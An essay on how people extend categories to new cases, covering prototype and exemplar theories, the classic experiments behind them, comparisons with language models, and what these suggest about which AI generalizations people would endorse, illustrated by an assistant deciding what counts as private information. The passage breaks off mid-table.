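# How people extend categories to new cases, and which AI generalizations they will endorse

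## Extending a category to a new case, and endorsing someone else's extension

Categorizing means treating a thing as a member of a kind, such as treating an animal as a dog, a payment as a bribe, or a line in a report as confidential. Psychologists distinguish the concept, which is a mental representation, from the category, which is the set of things the concept picks out. In *Concepts and Categories*, Medin and Rips use a flashlight to illustrate the purpose of categorizing. Someone who recognizes a cylindrical object as a flashlight can infer, before touching it, that it has batteries and a switch and will produce a beam.

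Most of the things people categorize are new to them. A child who learned "dog" from the family pet has to decide whether the neighbor's animal is a dog too. Category extension is the decision that a category or word applies to a new item, and the term also refers to the resulting set of items. Psychologists have studied for about fifty years how children and adults make this decision. An AI system that learns a concept from a few examples has to make it too, and its decisions affect the people who use it. Research on human categories might therefore help predict how a person would extend a category and which extensions people will accept from an AI system.

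### Why examples leave a category open

Suppose an adult points at a pet and says "dog". Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, lists what the child could take the word to mean: this one animal's name, pets, dogs, poodles, mammals, animals, or anything spotted, four-legged or tired. Even if the child knows which object the adult has in mind, the child must still work out which other things, if any, the word applies to. More examples help, but they never cover the whole extension, and *What Homophones Say about Words* concludes that no learner could solve the problem without prior knowledge that limits the candidate meanings.

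The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1960, with the example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) quantifies the difficulty. If a picture has *n* visual attributes, and a concept is any combination of one or more of them, with an item belonging only if it has every attribute in the combination, then the picture fits 2ⁿ − 1 concepts. That is seven concepts for three attributes and 1,023 for ten.

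A negative example, meaning an item known to fall outside the concept, rules out every combination of attributes that it fully contains. If a positive picture has a cat's shape, a furry texture and a striped pattern, and a negative one is also furry and striped but has another shape, the negative rules out "furry", "striped" and "furry and striped". Four candidates remain, all of which include the cat's shape. To choose one of them, the learner has to make an assumption that the two pictures don't support, such as that a single attribute defines the concept.

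Ogata and colleagues tested how much such an assumption helps current AI models. Each puzzle gave a model one positive picture and a few negative ones, then asked it to classify further pictures. Guessing would score 0.5. With no information about how the concepts were built, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748. When the models were told that a single shape, texture or pattern defined each concept, their scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904. This information narrowed the range of possible concepts without describing any particular picture.

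Learners often get no examples of what falls outside a category. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) point out that everything resembles everything else along some dimension, so a learner needs to know which resemblances matter. They gave small language models four members of a category, such as four sports, and measured how this context shifted the models' internal representation of a word. A single fixed reweighting of features, fitted across many categories, accounted for more than 80% of the part of the shift that could be predicted without knowing the order of the examples. They interpret this to mean that the models learn during training which features tend to matter, and apply the same general weighting to any list. Most of the categories tested were familiar, so the result may not hold for a category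 that someone makes up on the spot.

Different assumptions lead to different extensions, even from identical examples. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition on psychological experiments, includes a trial with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought the same source was likely to produce 41 next. All three AI models tested answered that it was likely in every run, on the grounds that 41 is odd. The researchers picked this trial because the disagreement was so large, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

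An AI system may also not show that it had a choice between interpretations. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports on coding models that received incomplete task descriptions and wrote several programs for each. On a large fraction of the tasks, all the programs followed one interpretation, so comparing them would not have shown a user that the description allowed others.

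### How experiments ask

The most direct method is the membership judgment. The experimenter asks whether a penguin is a bird, or has the participant choose between two labels. The answers show where that person draws the category's boundary. Even infants can take part, because they tend to look at a picture when they hear its name. In *When Does an Ostrich Become a Bird?*, Meints, Plunkett and Harris found that 12-month-olds looked more at the named picture if it showed a typical member of the category, but not if it showed an atypical one.

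A word-extension task introduces an invented word. In the version Caplan describes, the participant meets a puppet that speaks an alien language, sees a dalmatian called a "fep", and picks out the other feps from 24 pictures. Eight are animals: two more dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, and four other animals. The other sixteen are vegetables and vehicles, arranged in the same way. The choices show how broadly the participant interprets the word. They show less about how people build a category from nothing, because participants already have the categories "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies new words for new visual concepts in both people and vision-language models, which are AI models that take pictures as well as text.

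In a property induction task, participants might learn that white oaks contain phloem, a plant tissue, and then say whether other oaks contain it too. The task measures what people infer from shared category membership, which can differ from what they call things. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho report in *Categorization and Concepts* that people form different categories when trying to make good inferences than when trying to sort objects into clearly separate groups. They also note that people think dolphins share many features with fish but still class dolphins as mammals.

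In typicality ratings, people judge how good an example of its category something is. A canary rates higher than a penguin as a bird, and Medin and Rips report that such ratings closely follow the number of characteristic features an item has. A penguin is still a bird despite its low rating, so an AI system could reproduce people's typicality ratings well and still exclude things that everyone includes. Medin and Rips warn more generally that studying one use of concepts in isolation can mislead researchers about how concepts are structured.

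### Giving an answer, accepting one, and standing by it

All of these tasks usually ask for the participant's own answer, and most experiments on categories measure nothing else. When someone delegates a decision to an AI system, the system extends the category and the person has to decide whether to accept its answer. They might accept an answer they would never have given, or reject an answer at first and accept it later. Researchers therefore need to find out what a person would answer unprompted, what the same person accepts from someone else, and what they still accept after thinking it over. Endorsement, in the strict sense, means accepting another's extension as right after seeing both the case and the reasons.

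One experiment with young children shows how far extending a category can diverge from endorsing someone else's extension. In *The impact of counter-perceptual testimony on children's categorization after a delay*, Ronfard, Lane and colleagues (2017) showed 71 children aged three to five pictures of hybrids, such as an animal with 75% cat features and 25% dog features. The children first chose a label themselves, and about two thirds of the time they chose the one that matched most of the features. An adult on video then contradicted whichever label they had chosen. The children were then asked an induction question, such as whether the animal barks or meows.

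The children's answers followed the adult's label 77% of the time when it matched most of the features, and 67% when it did not. The researchers tested the same children again 4 to 44 days later, without reminding them of the first session. Acceptance held steady for labels that had matched most of the features but declined for those that had not. Among children who had gone along with a badly fitting label, the estimated chance of using it was 75% after one week and 38% after five. The evidence for this decline is borderline (p = .07 for the key interaction), but the study still illustrates how a child can disagree with an adult's extension, act on it a minute later, and drop it within the month.

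Ronfard and colleagues did not measure endorsement in the strict sense. The adult gave the children a label without reasons, so the children were deferring to the adult. Several weeks passed, but that does not count as reflection.

*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of reflection more directly, with adults and cases from philosophy. In a typical case, a person looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and participants judge whether she knows that it is a barn. This is also a membership judgment, with "knowledge" as the category. Participants' judgments did not change when they had to wait before answering, were paid, were asked to give reasons or were primed to think analytically.

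First answers may not always survive reflection. Kneer and colleagues tested what they call a thin kind of reflection, which amounts to attention and effort. Some philosophers mean a thicker kind, a conversation in which someone varies the example and draws out the implications of each answer. None of the four manipulations showed participants another person's answer and reasons, which is what a user of an AI system would see. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, a review of this research, finds reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgment, though the links may depend on factors that researchers have not yet identified.

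### Armstrong's problem of concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at Aligned AI, treats extending categories as a central problem for AI. He calls it concept extrapolation, which means taking a concept defined in a narrow setting and carrying it safely into a wider one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay reliably came with it. An AI police officer using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

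Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term "model splintering" for what went wrong there. Features that had always occurred together stop doing so when the world, or the system's model of it, changes. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness, a label for a set of features that includes a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and saying "I am happy" in a survey. An AI system that learned the concept from cases where these features all agree has no instructions for a case where they do not.

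In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places all extensions of a category to new cases on one continuum. A car in a new color is at the easy end, because it is obviously still a car. At the other end, the basic terms in which a system describes the world have changed, and it may be quite unclear what the old concept now covers. In his toy example, which lies in between, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad" printed on them. It is then shown a frowning face with "happy" printed on it.

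Armstrong proposes that the system should detect the split and produce several candidate concepts. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a training method for learning several concepts that fit the training examples equally well but classify new ones differently.

Someone still has to choose among the candidate extensions. Franklin and colleagues say that an extrapolation should preserve as much of the concept's meaning as possible, but this criterion does not always identify a single best candidate. Armstrong himself points out that the everyday idea of temperature can legitimately be extended in two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to the felt sensation of warmth. The primer also calls for an AI system to reason about its concepts in a way "that would be seen as appropriate by a human being". This standard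 depends on what people would endorse, so experiments that record only people's own answers provide indirect evidence about it.

### An illustration: "private information"

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a report and keep private information out of it. The user gives examples of what to leave out: a home address, a personal phone number and a medical result. While writing, the assistant comes across a company's published switchboard number and a map of someone's daily running route.

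Each reading in the table fits all three examples, and between them they produce every possible pair of decisions.

| Possible meaning of "private information" | Switchboard number | Running route |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, phone numbers and medical results, whoever they belong to | Leave out | Include |
| Facts about an individual that a stranger could misuse | Include | Leave out |
| The kind of entry found in an employer's personnel file | Include | Include |
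| Any specific detail about a person or an organization | Leave out | Leave out |

A negative example would help. If the user added that the company's postal address can stay in, that would rule out the first and last readings. The switchboard number could then go in under either of the other two, but the running route would still be undecided.

Any claim that the user agrees also has to specify when, because the user's answer can change. Beforehand, the user might well say that a map of a run is harmless. If the assistant removes the map and explains that the route starts and ends at the runner's front door, the same user may accept the removal. A week later, after thinking about what the report needed the map for, the user may want it back with the first and last streets cut off.

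Psychologists have four main accounts of how people get from examples to a decision, and each can apply to both of the assistant's cases. On the prototype account, people compare a new item with a summary of the category's typical features. On the exemplar account, they compare it with the individual members they remember. On the essentialist account, people believe that members of a category share a hidden nature, and they judge whether the new item has it. On the Bayesian account, people weigh each candidate category by how plausible it was before they saw the examples and by how likely someone with that category in mind would be to pick those examples.

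## The prototype account: closeness to a typical member

Until the middle of the 20th century, most philosophers and psychologists assumed that a category is defined by a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has. On this view, a thing either meets the definition or doesn't, and no member is a better example than another. *Concepts*, a textbook chapter by Levering and Kurtz, describes how hard such definitions are to find. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, and people in one experiment were willing to call someone with no grandchildren a "grandmother".

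The prototype account replaces the definition with a prototype, a summary of typical features, so an item can lack some of those features and still belong to the category.

### Better and worse examples

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch provided the best-known evidence for this account. In 1975 she asked 200 American college students to rate various items from 1 to 7 by how good an example of furniture each was. Chair and sofa ranked highest, lamp ranked 31st, and telephone ranked 60th.

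These ratings predict a good deal of other behavior. According to Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a teaching module for psychology students, people recognize typical members faster, learn them earlier and mention them first. They also learn a new category more easily from typical examples. Familiarity explains only a little of this. Most people see rugs as often as tables, but they consider a table a much better example of furniture.

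In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that an item is typical when it shares many features with other members of its category and few with members of other categories. They took the term "family resemblance" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word covers may be linked by overlapping similarities, with no feature common to all.

To test this, they had 400 students list the features of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories. They weighted each feature by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its features. The scores put the items in nearly the same order as the typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

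In four categories, only one feature was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a definition, even when they can't give one, because they think of its most typical members, which do have a lot in common.

The students had known these categories for years, so the correlations could not show that shared features make an item typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore taught 30 other students artificial categories made of letter strings. In the category shown in the table, M and Q each occur in five of the six strings and have a weight of 5, while J and S each occur in one and have a weight of 1.

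| Strings | Letter weights | Score | Average errors while learning | Reaction time after learning | Typicality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHMQB, HMQBL | 3+4+5+5+4, 4+5+5+4+3 | 21 | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| XPHMQ, MQBLF | 2+3+4+5+5, 5+5+4+3+2 | 19 | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| JXPHM, QBLFS | 1+2+3+4+5, 5+4+3+2+1 | 15 | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

Each student saw different letters arranged in the same structure, with the letters of each string scrambled, so the pattern was not obvious. Students still learned the high-scoring strings with fewer errors, recognized them faster and ranked them as better examples.

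In another experiment, all the strings in a category resembled one another equally, but some shared letters with the rival category. Students averaged 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most, and they ranked the overlapping strings as worse examples. A member therefore seems less typical of its category when it resembles members of a rival one.

### An average that nobody had seen

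If people store a summary, they should recognize an item that matches it even if they have never seen that item. Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the genesis of abstract ideas*, tested this with patterns of dots. In this kind of experiment, the researcher places nine dots at random to make each prototype, then moves each dot slightly to make distorted versions. Participants learn to sort the distorted versions into categories without seeing the prototypes.

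Posner and Keele found that people then classified the unseen prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. In later experiments of this kind, people were generally very accurate on the prototype and the patterns they had trained on, and fairly accurate on new distorted versions. The prototype account also predicts that accuracy on new patterns falls gradually as distortion increases. Memory for individual patterns might produce the same results, because the prototype is close to many of the studied patterns.

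### From distance to membership

In its simplest form, the rule is that people put an item in the category whose prototype it most resembles. Psychologists often write it in three steps, here for a choice between categories A and B:

- Distance from A: d(A) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − pᵢ|
- Similarity to A: s(A) = e^(−c·d(A))
- Probability of choosing A: s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here xᵢ is the item's value on feature *i*, pᵢ is the prototype's value, and wᵢ is how much the feature matters. The constant *c* controls how fast similarity falls with distance. If *c* is 1, an item at distance 1 from A and 3 from B goes into A with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.73 at distances of 1.5 and 2.5, and 0.5 at equal distances.

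Researchers differ on what the prototype's values are. If the prototype is an average, it may have values that no member has. Someone who had seen only very small and very large hammers would have a medium-sized prototype. If the prototype consists of the most common values, it would be a very small hammer or a very large one.

This rule gives a probability that changes smoothly as an item gets less typical, whereas a definition gives a yes or a no. Noba's example is a rug, which is found in the home like a chair but differs from most furniture in its structure and use. People may count it as furniture one day and not the next. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) found in *Natural categories* that people agree that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagree about bookends. The rule can also produce an almost sharp boundary if *c* is large enough.

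Typicality ratings alone can't show that membership is a matter of degree. Levering and Kurtz cite an experiment in which people rated 4 a better example of an even number than 34, though "even number" has an exact definition. Someone can therefore consider an item a poor example of a category without doubting that it belongs.

The ratings also don't show how people process categories mentally. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch stated that her principles concerned why a culture has the categories it has, not how adults process them. One principle was that a system of categories should provide the most information for the least mental effort.

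### Prototype structure in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for this structure in more than 40 language models. They compared the models with human membership and typicality ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, which they digitized from studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Two words are close if their lists are similar. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the developers don't release the embeddings.

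The models' broad groupings matched the human categories. The researchers had a clustering program sort the items by their embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. The size of the match is less certain than its existence, because Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the input-layer embeddings, but most of the input-layer scores in their appendix are below 0.15.

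The models' embeddings did not closely match people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category. The researchers measured how close each item was to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. Most of the correlations were below 0.2. The highest came from two small text models trained to match captions with pictures, which reached 0.53 on a set of 48 items but only about 0.3 on the two larger sets. A model's embeddings can therefore group robins and penguins with other birds without placing robins nearer the center of the category.

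Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. They scored each grouping by adding two quantities, with a lower total meaning more efficient compression. The first is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. This is 1 bit when eight items are sorted into two groups of four, and 2 bits when they are sorted into four pairs. The second is how widely the items in each group are spread around its center, which usually shrinks as the groups get smaller. The models' groupings had a lower total than the human categories. The researchers infer that training pushes models toward statistical efficiency, while people keep apparently inefficient detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

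The inference about people is weak. Human categories don't come with embeddings, so the researchers apparently had to measure the spread of both kinds of grouping inside the models' embeddings. The clustering program works by reducing that spread, which gives the models' groupings an advantage. The study also didn't measure how flexibly people reason with their categories. The claim about models has more support, because *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also reports that open-weight models come close to optimal compression.

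Embeddings may also miss structure that shows up in a model's answers. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, note that earlier studies generally found typicality effects in language models. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports models' estimates of how likely a category member is to have a feature and how likely something with the feature is to be a member, the quantities behind family resemblance. The models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first quantity and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.78 and 0.77, although the embeddings of a smaller model in the same series barely tracked typicality in Shani and colleagues' tests.

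Models may favor typical members even more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models a range of categories and asked them to name one member of each. For trees, 95% of the models answered "oak", while 31% of people gave it as their first answer. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader group's answers would probably have varied more. Naming an oak also doesn't show whether a model would accept a palm as a tree.

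Models agree less with people about what typically happens in everyday situations. Of the 28 combinations of model and prompting method in *Hey, guess what* (2026), only GPT-5.4 prompted to reason step by step scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These judgments were about events, so they are only indirect evidence about which items belong to a category.

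### What the account predicts about endorsement

If people judge an AI system's category extensions by the same rule they use for their own, their acceptance should fall steadily as the new cases get further from typical ones. This remains a prediction, because Rosch and Mervis, Posner and Keele, and the others recorded only people's own answers. The children in Ronfard and colleagues' study followed badly fitting labels somewhat less often than well-fitting ones, but the study had only two levels of fit, which is too few to show a steady decline.

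The even-number result suggests that people might instead fully accept everything they regard as a member, however atypical, and reject everything past a certain point. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would have to show people an AI system's decisions across the whole range of typicality, with its reasons, and see whether acceptance declines gradually or drops sharply.

In the case of the assistant that has to keep private information out of a report, the user's examples were a home address, a personal phone number and a medical result. Suppose the relevant features are "about one individual", which all three examples have, "helps a stranger reach that person", which two have, and "is a phone number", which one has. A family-resemblance score weights these features 3, 2 and 1, by the number of examples that have them, and adds up the weights of the features an item has. The running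 route scores 5, the same as the home address, and the company's switchboard number scores 1. On this account, the user should readily accept the removal of the route and object to the removal of the number.

Now suppose the features are "fits on one line of a form", "is a contact detail" and "is a phone number". With the same weights of 3, 2 and 1, the switchboard number now scores 6, as much as the personal phone number, and the route scores 0. The prototype rule can't determine which list of features is right. Levering and Kurtz describe the general criticism that accounts based on similarity require someone to choose the features and their weights before comparing anything.

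Once the features are settled, the prediction is easy to test. With the first list, the assistant could remove a full map of the route, a map without the streets near the runner's home, or just the name of the park where the run takes place. Each would be less useful than the one before to a stranger trying to find the runner, so the user should be a little less likely to accept each removal.

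## The exemplar account: closeness to remembered cases

People may also extend a category without having a summary of it. On the exemplar account, they remember individual members and compare a new item with those. Someone who has lived with a hairless cat will recognize another one at once, even though neither looks like a typical cat.

Goldstone and colleagues explain that remembering individual cases can be sensible because a learner often doesn't know which features will matter later. A remembered case keeps details that a summary would discard. But irrelevant details can then affect later decisions. Goldstone and colleagues cite a study in which doctors diagnosed skin disorders more easily when a case resembled one they had already seen, even if the resemblance was in features they knew were irrelevant.

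### From remembered cases to a decision

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item brings similar remembered items to mind, along with their categories. In their context model, the similarity of two items on each feature is a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for a match, and their overall similarity is the product of these numbers.

Because the model multiplies the numbers, one difference can outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but isn't alive. If the number for "alive" is close to 0, the product is also close to 0, however well the other features match. If people added up the matches instead, a mannequin would seem nearly human.

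Multiplication also favors one close match over two moderate ones. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. A remembered case with one mismatch and another with three have a combined similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two cases with two mismatches each have a combined similarity of only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although both pairs have four mismatches in total.

In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model to features that vary continuously, such as size and brightness. His generalized context model uses the same distance and similarity formulas as the prototype rule, but applies them to every remembered member:

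- Distance from a remembered member *m*: d(m) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − mᵢ|
- Similarity to that member: s(m) = e^(−c·d(m))
- Summed similarity to A: S(A) = Σ s(m), over all remembered members of A
- Probability of choosing A: S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

Here mᵢ is the remembered member's value on feature *i*. As before, xᵢ is the new item's value, and *c*, called sensitivity, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Adding the distances and then taking the exponential is the same as multiplying a separate similarity for each feature, so one large difference can still rule an item out.

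The attention weight wᵢ is the share of attention that feature *i* receives. Researchers usually make the weights add up to 1, so attending more to one feature means attending less to the others. Suppose a new item differs from a remembered one by 1 unit in shape and 3 units in size, and *c* is 1. With equal weights, the distance is 2 and the similarity is 0.14. If shape gets 90% of the attention, the distance falls to 1.2 and the similarity rises to 0.30.

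In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used the errors people made in identifying 16 items to estimate how similar the items were to one another. He then used these estimates to accurately predict how people would categorize the same items in four tasks, but he had to assume that people shift their attention between features from one task to the next.

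### Where the prototype and exemplar rules disagree

The two accounts often predict the same behavior. For example, both predict that Posner and Keele's participants would easily classify prototypes they had never seen. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also applies summed similarity to typicality ratings. On the exemplar account, a robin would count as a typical bird because it resembles many remembered birds.

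Forgetting also doesn't clearly distinguish the accounts. Over several days, people's accuracy falls more on the patterns they studied than on the unseen prototype. This could mean that they stored a summary, but Medin and Schaffer showed that fading memories of individual patterns could have the same effect. As details fade, different patterns become easier to confuse, so a studied pattern loses much of the benefit of matching its own memory exactly, which the prototype never had.

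The rules disagree when a category has an outlying member. Suppose items vary on one dimension, category A has members at 1, 2 and 9, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. A new item lies at 8.5, and *c* is 1.

| Remembered member | Distance from the new item | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 7.5 | 0.001 |
| A at 2 | 6.5 | 0.002 |
| A at 9 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| B at 5 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| B at 6 | 2.5 | 0.082 |
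| B at 7 | 1.5 | 0.223 |

The similarities add up to 0.609 for A and 0.335 for B, so the exemplar rule puts the item in A with a probability of about 64%. The prototype rule first averages the members, which gives 4 for A and 6 for B. The item is 4.5 from A's average and 2.5 from B's, so the probability of A is about 12%. The member at 9 accounts for nearly all of A's support under the exemplar rule, but it shifts A's average only part of the way toward the new item.

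The size of the disagreement depends on *c*. The exemplar rule gives A 86% if *c* is 2, but only 47% if *c* is 0.5, because distant members then count for more. Researchers usually estimate *c* from the same answers they are trying to explain, so an exemplar model can fit a wide range of behavior.

### The "5-4" categories

Medin and Schaffer tested the accounts against each other using items that the two rules would rank differently. In their first experiment, they paired new cards so that prototype models predicted equally strong judgments for both. One card in each pair closely resembled two studied members of one category and none of the other, while its partner closely resembled one member of each. Across the pairs, people put the first kind of card in the predicted category more often. However, one of the studied cards looked more like a member of the rival category, so critics could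 say that these weren't proper categories.

The second experiment avoided this objection. Thirty-two volunteers learned to sort nine cards, five in category A and four in B. The cards showed geometric figures that differed in color, shape, size and number. Each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0.

| Category A | Average errors | Category B | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 4.9 | 1100 | 5.5 |
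| 1010 | 3.3 | 0110 | 5.2 |
| 1011 | 3.2 | 0001 | 3.9 |
| 1101 | 4.8 | 0000 | 3.1 |
| 0111 | 4.5 | | |

The important comparison is between cards 1110 and 1010. The prototype of A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value on every feature. Card 1110 differs from the prototype only on the fourth feature, while card 1010 differs on both the second and the fourth. The prototype account therefore can't predict that 1010 will be easier to learn than 1110, however people weight the features.

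The exemplar account predicts this for a wide range of weights. Card 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no member of B. Card 1110 is one feature away from one other member of A and two members of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar rule gives an 85% probability of choosing A for 1010 and a 71% probability for 1110.

People made fewer errors on 1010, as the exemplar account predicts. They also classified it more confidently in a test after training, but the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. The task was hard, and 13 of the 32 volunteers never got through all nine cards without a mistake.

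Other researchers used the same structure at least 30 times, with materials ranging from yearbook photographs to drawings of rocket ships. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reanalyzed 30 of these data sets in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). They argued that the categories encourage people to memorize, because there are few items and no clear pattern to learn. They also found that exemplar models fit better only because they reproduced people's better performance on items seen in training. Other models fit equally well once Smith and Minda gave them the same ability. The data sets as a whole did not show one important result that exemplar theory predicts.

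Smith and Minda's earlier experiments, reported in *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), support the idea that the type of category affects which model fits better. They tracked people's answers during learning. For small categories that were hard to tell apart, the exemplar model fit better even at the start. For larger, more distinct categories, the prototype model had a strong early advantage that slowly disappeared.

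Exemplar theorists replied that people's answers can change without a switch from prototypes to exemplars. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity changes, because people redistribute their attention and become more or less sensitive to differences. This can explain the data with one process, but it makes the exemplar account harder to refute, since researchers have to establish independently that attention or sensitivity changed.

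A category could also have more than one prototype. Someone might have one summary for small dogs and another for large ones, plus a separate memory of a dog that fits neither. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms applied a model of this kind to the same 30 data sets in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. Such models range from a prototype model, with one prototype per category, to an exemplar model, with one for every member.

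The evidence is strongest against the idea that people store only a single average. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) compared categories that a weighted sum of features can separate perfectly with categories that it can't. People learned the second kind more easily, although a simple prototype rule can't fully master it. Even updated prototype models could not explain this. Exemplar models could, but so could models that form more complex summaries, so the result doesn't show that people store every case.

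### Extending a category away from its examples

Conaway and Kurtz (2016) challenge both accounts in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*. In their experiment, students learned two categories of squares that varied in size and shading. For some students, category A contained small dark squares and large light ones, while B contained only small light ones. The students then classified nine large dark squares, a combination they had not seen.

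These new squares were closer to A's members than to B's. The middle one averaged 1.67 units from A's members and 3 from B's. The new squares were also closer to A's prototype, a medium-sized gray square, than to B's members. Both accounts therefore predict that people will choose A or, at most, be undecided.

Yet 9 of the 30 students put at least six of the nine squares in B, as did 8 of 30 and 14 of 31 in two follow-up experiments. These students were not simply guessing, because in the first follow-up they also gave consistent answers about squares from three other untrained regions. Only 2 of the 14 in the last experiment rated the new squares as more similar to B's members than to A's.

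Conaway and Kurtz propose that these students learned how size and shade are related within each category. In category A, larger squares are lighter. If B follows the opposite pattern, larger squares should be darker, and a large dark square belongs in B. A model that learns such patterns within each category produced both kinds of answer, depending on its random starting values and the order of the examples.

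The students might also have followed a rule, such as "A is small and dark or large and light, and everything else is B". But Conaway and Kurtz point out that shorter rules also fit the examples and put the new squares in A, and that the leading rule-based model assumes people try short rules first. Whichever explanation is right, about a third of the students across the three experiments extended a category to items closer to the other category's examples.

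### Predicting how people sort rocks

Both rules require a measure of how far apart items are. Researchers choose the features of geometric shapes themselves, but with photographs they have to find out which features people notice. Rocks have become a common test because they vary in complicated ways and geologists have classified them. Nosofsky and Meagher taught people rock categories and then asked which pictures they had seen before. An exemplar model explained the answers better than a prototype or cluster-based model, though it needed an addition to explain why people recognized some studied rocks better than others.

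Researchers usually place rocks in a feature space by asking people how similar pairs of rocks look. Multidimensional scaling then represents each rock as a point, so that rocks people consider similar lie close together. Collecting these judgments is laborious because 360 pictures form 64,620 pairs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths have instead used features from deep neural networks to model how people categorize natural images.

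In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had AI models each rate the visual similarity of every pair of the 360 rock pictures from 1 to 9. They turned the ratings into an eight-dimensional space, which they used in Nosofsky's exemplar model to try to predict how often people in an earlier experiment had assigned each of 120 rocks to each of ten categories.

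Their basic version gave all eight dimensions equal weight and had three adjustable numbers: sensitivity, a rate of random guessing, and an exponent γ for how consistently people choose the better-supported category. The rule raises the summed similarities to the power γ before comparing them. If γ is 2, the 64% in the one-dimensional example becomes 77%.

| Source of the similarity space | Variation explained, basic model | Variation explained, with five more features and attention weights |
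|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (two prompts) | 89.1–89.5% | 92.7–92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's similarity ratings predicted people's classifications better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so collecting more might remove GPT-4o's advantage. That advantage was already small once the researchers added five features that people had rated and fitted the attention weights, and Llama 4 Scout's disappeared.

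The study shows that some AI models' similarity ratings contain a lot of information about how people sort rocks. It doesn't show that the models would sort rocks the same way people do, because they only rated similarity and never learned the categories. It also doesn't favor exemplars over prototypes, because the researchers didn't fit a prototype model. They tested only rocks, and the ratings may be less useful for categories that depend on more than appearance.

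### What the account predicts about endorsement

If people judge an AI system's extensions by comparing them with remembered cases, they should accept an odd extension more readily when they know of a similar odd case. On the prototype account, one odd case should make little difference, because it barely changes the average. None of these experiments tested this prediction either.

Suppose the assistant writing a report removes a company's published switchboard number as private information. The user has given the three original examples of private information and has also said that the company's postal address can stay in. Suppose the user also remembers an earlier report that included a published reception number. A stalker used that number to reach an employee, and the user has treated it as private ever since.

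The table compares each remembered case with the switchboard number on four features. Each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3.

| Remembered case | About one individual | Known to help a stranger reach someone | Unpublished | Phone number | Similarity to the switchboard number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard number (new item) | No | No | No | Yes | – |
| Home address (private) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.008 |
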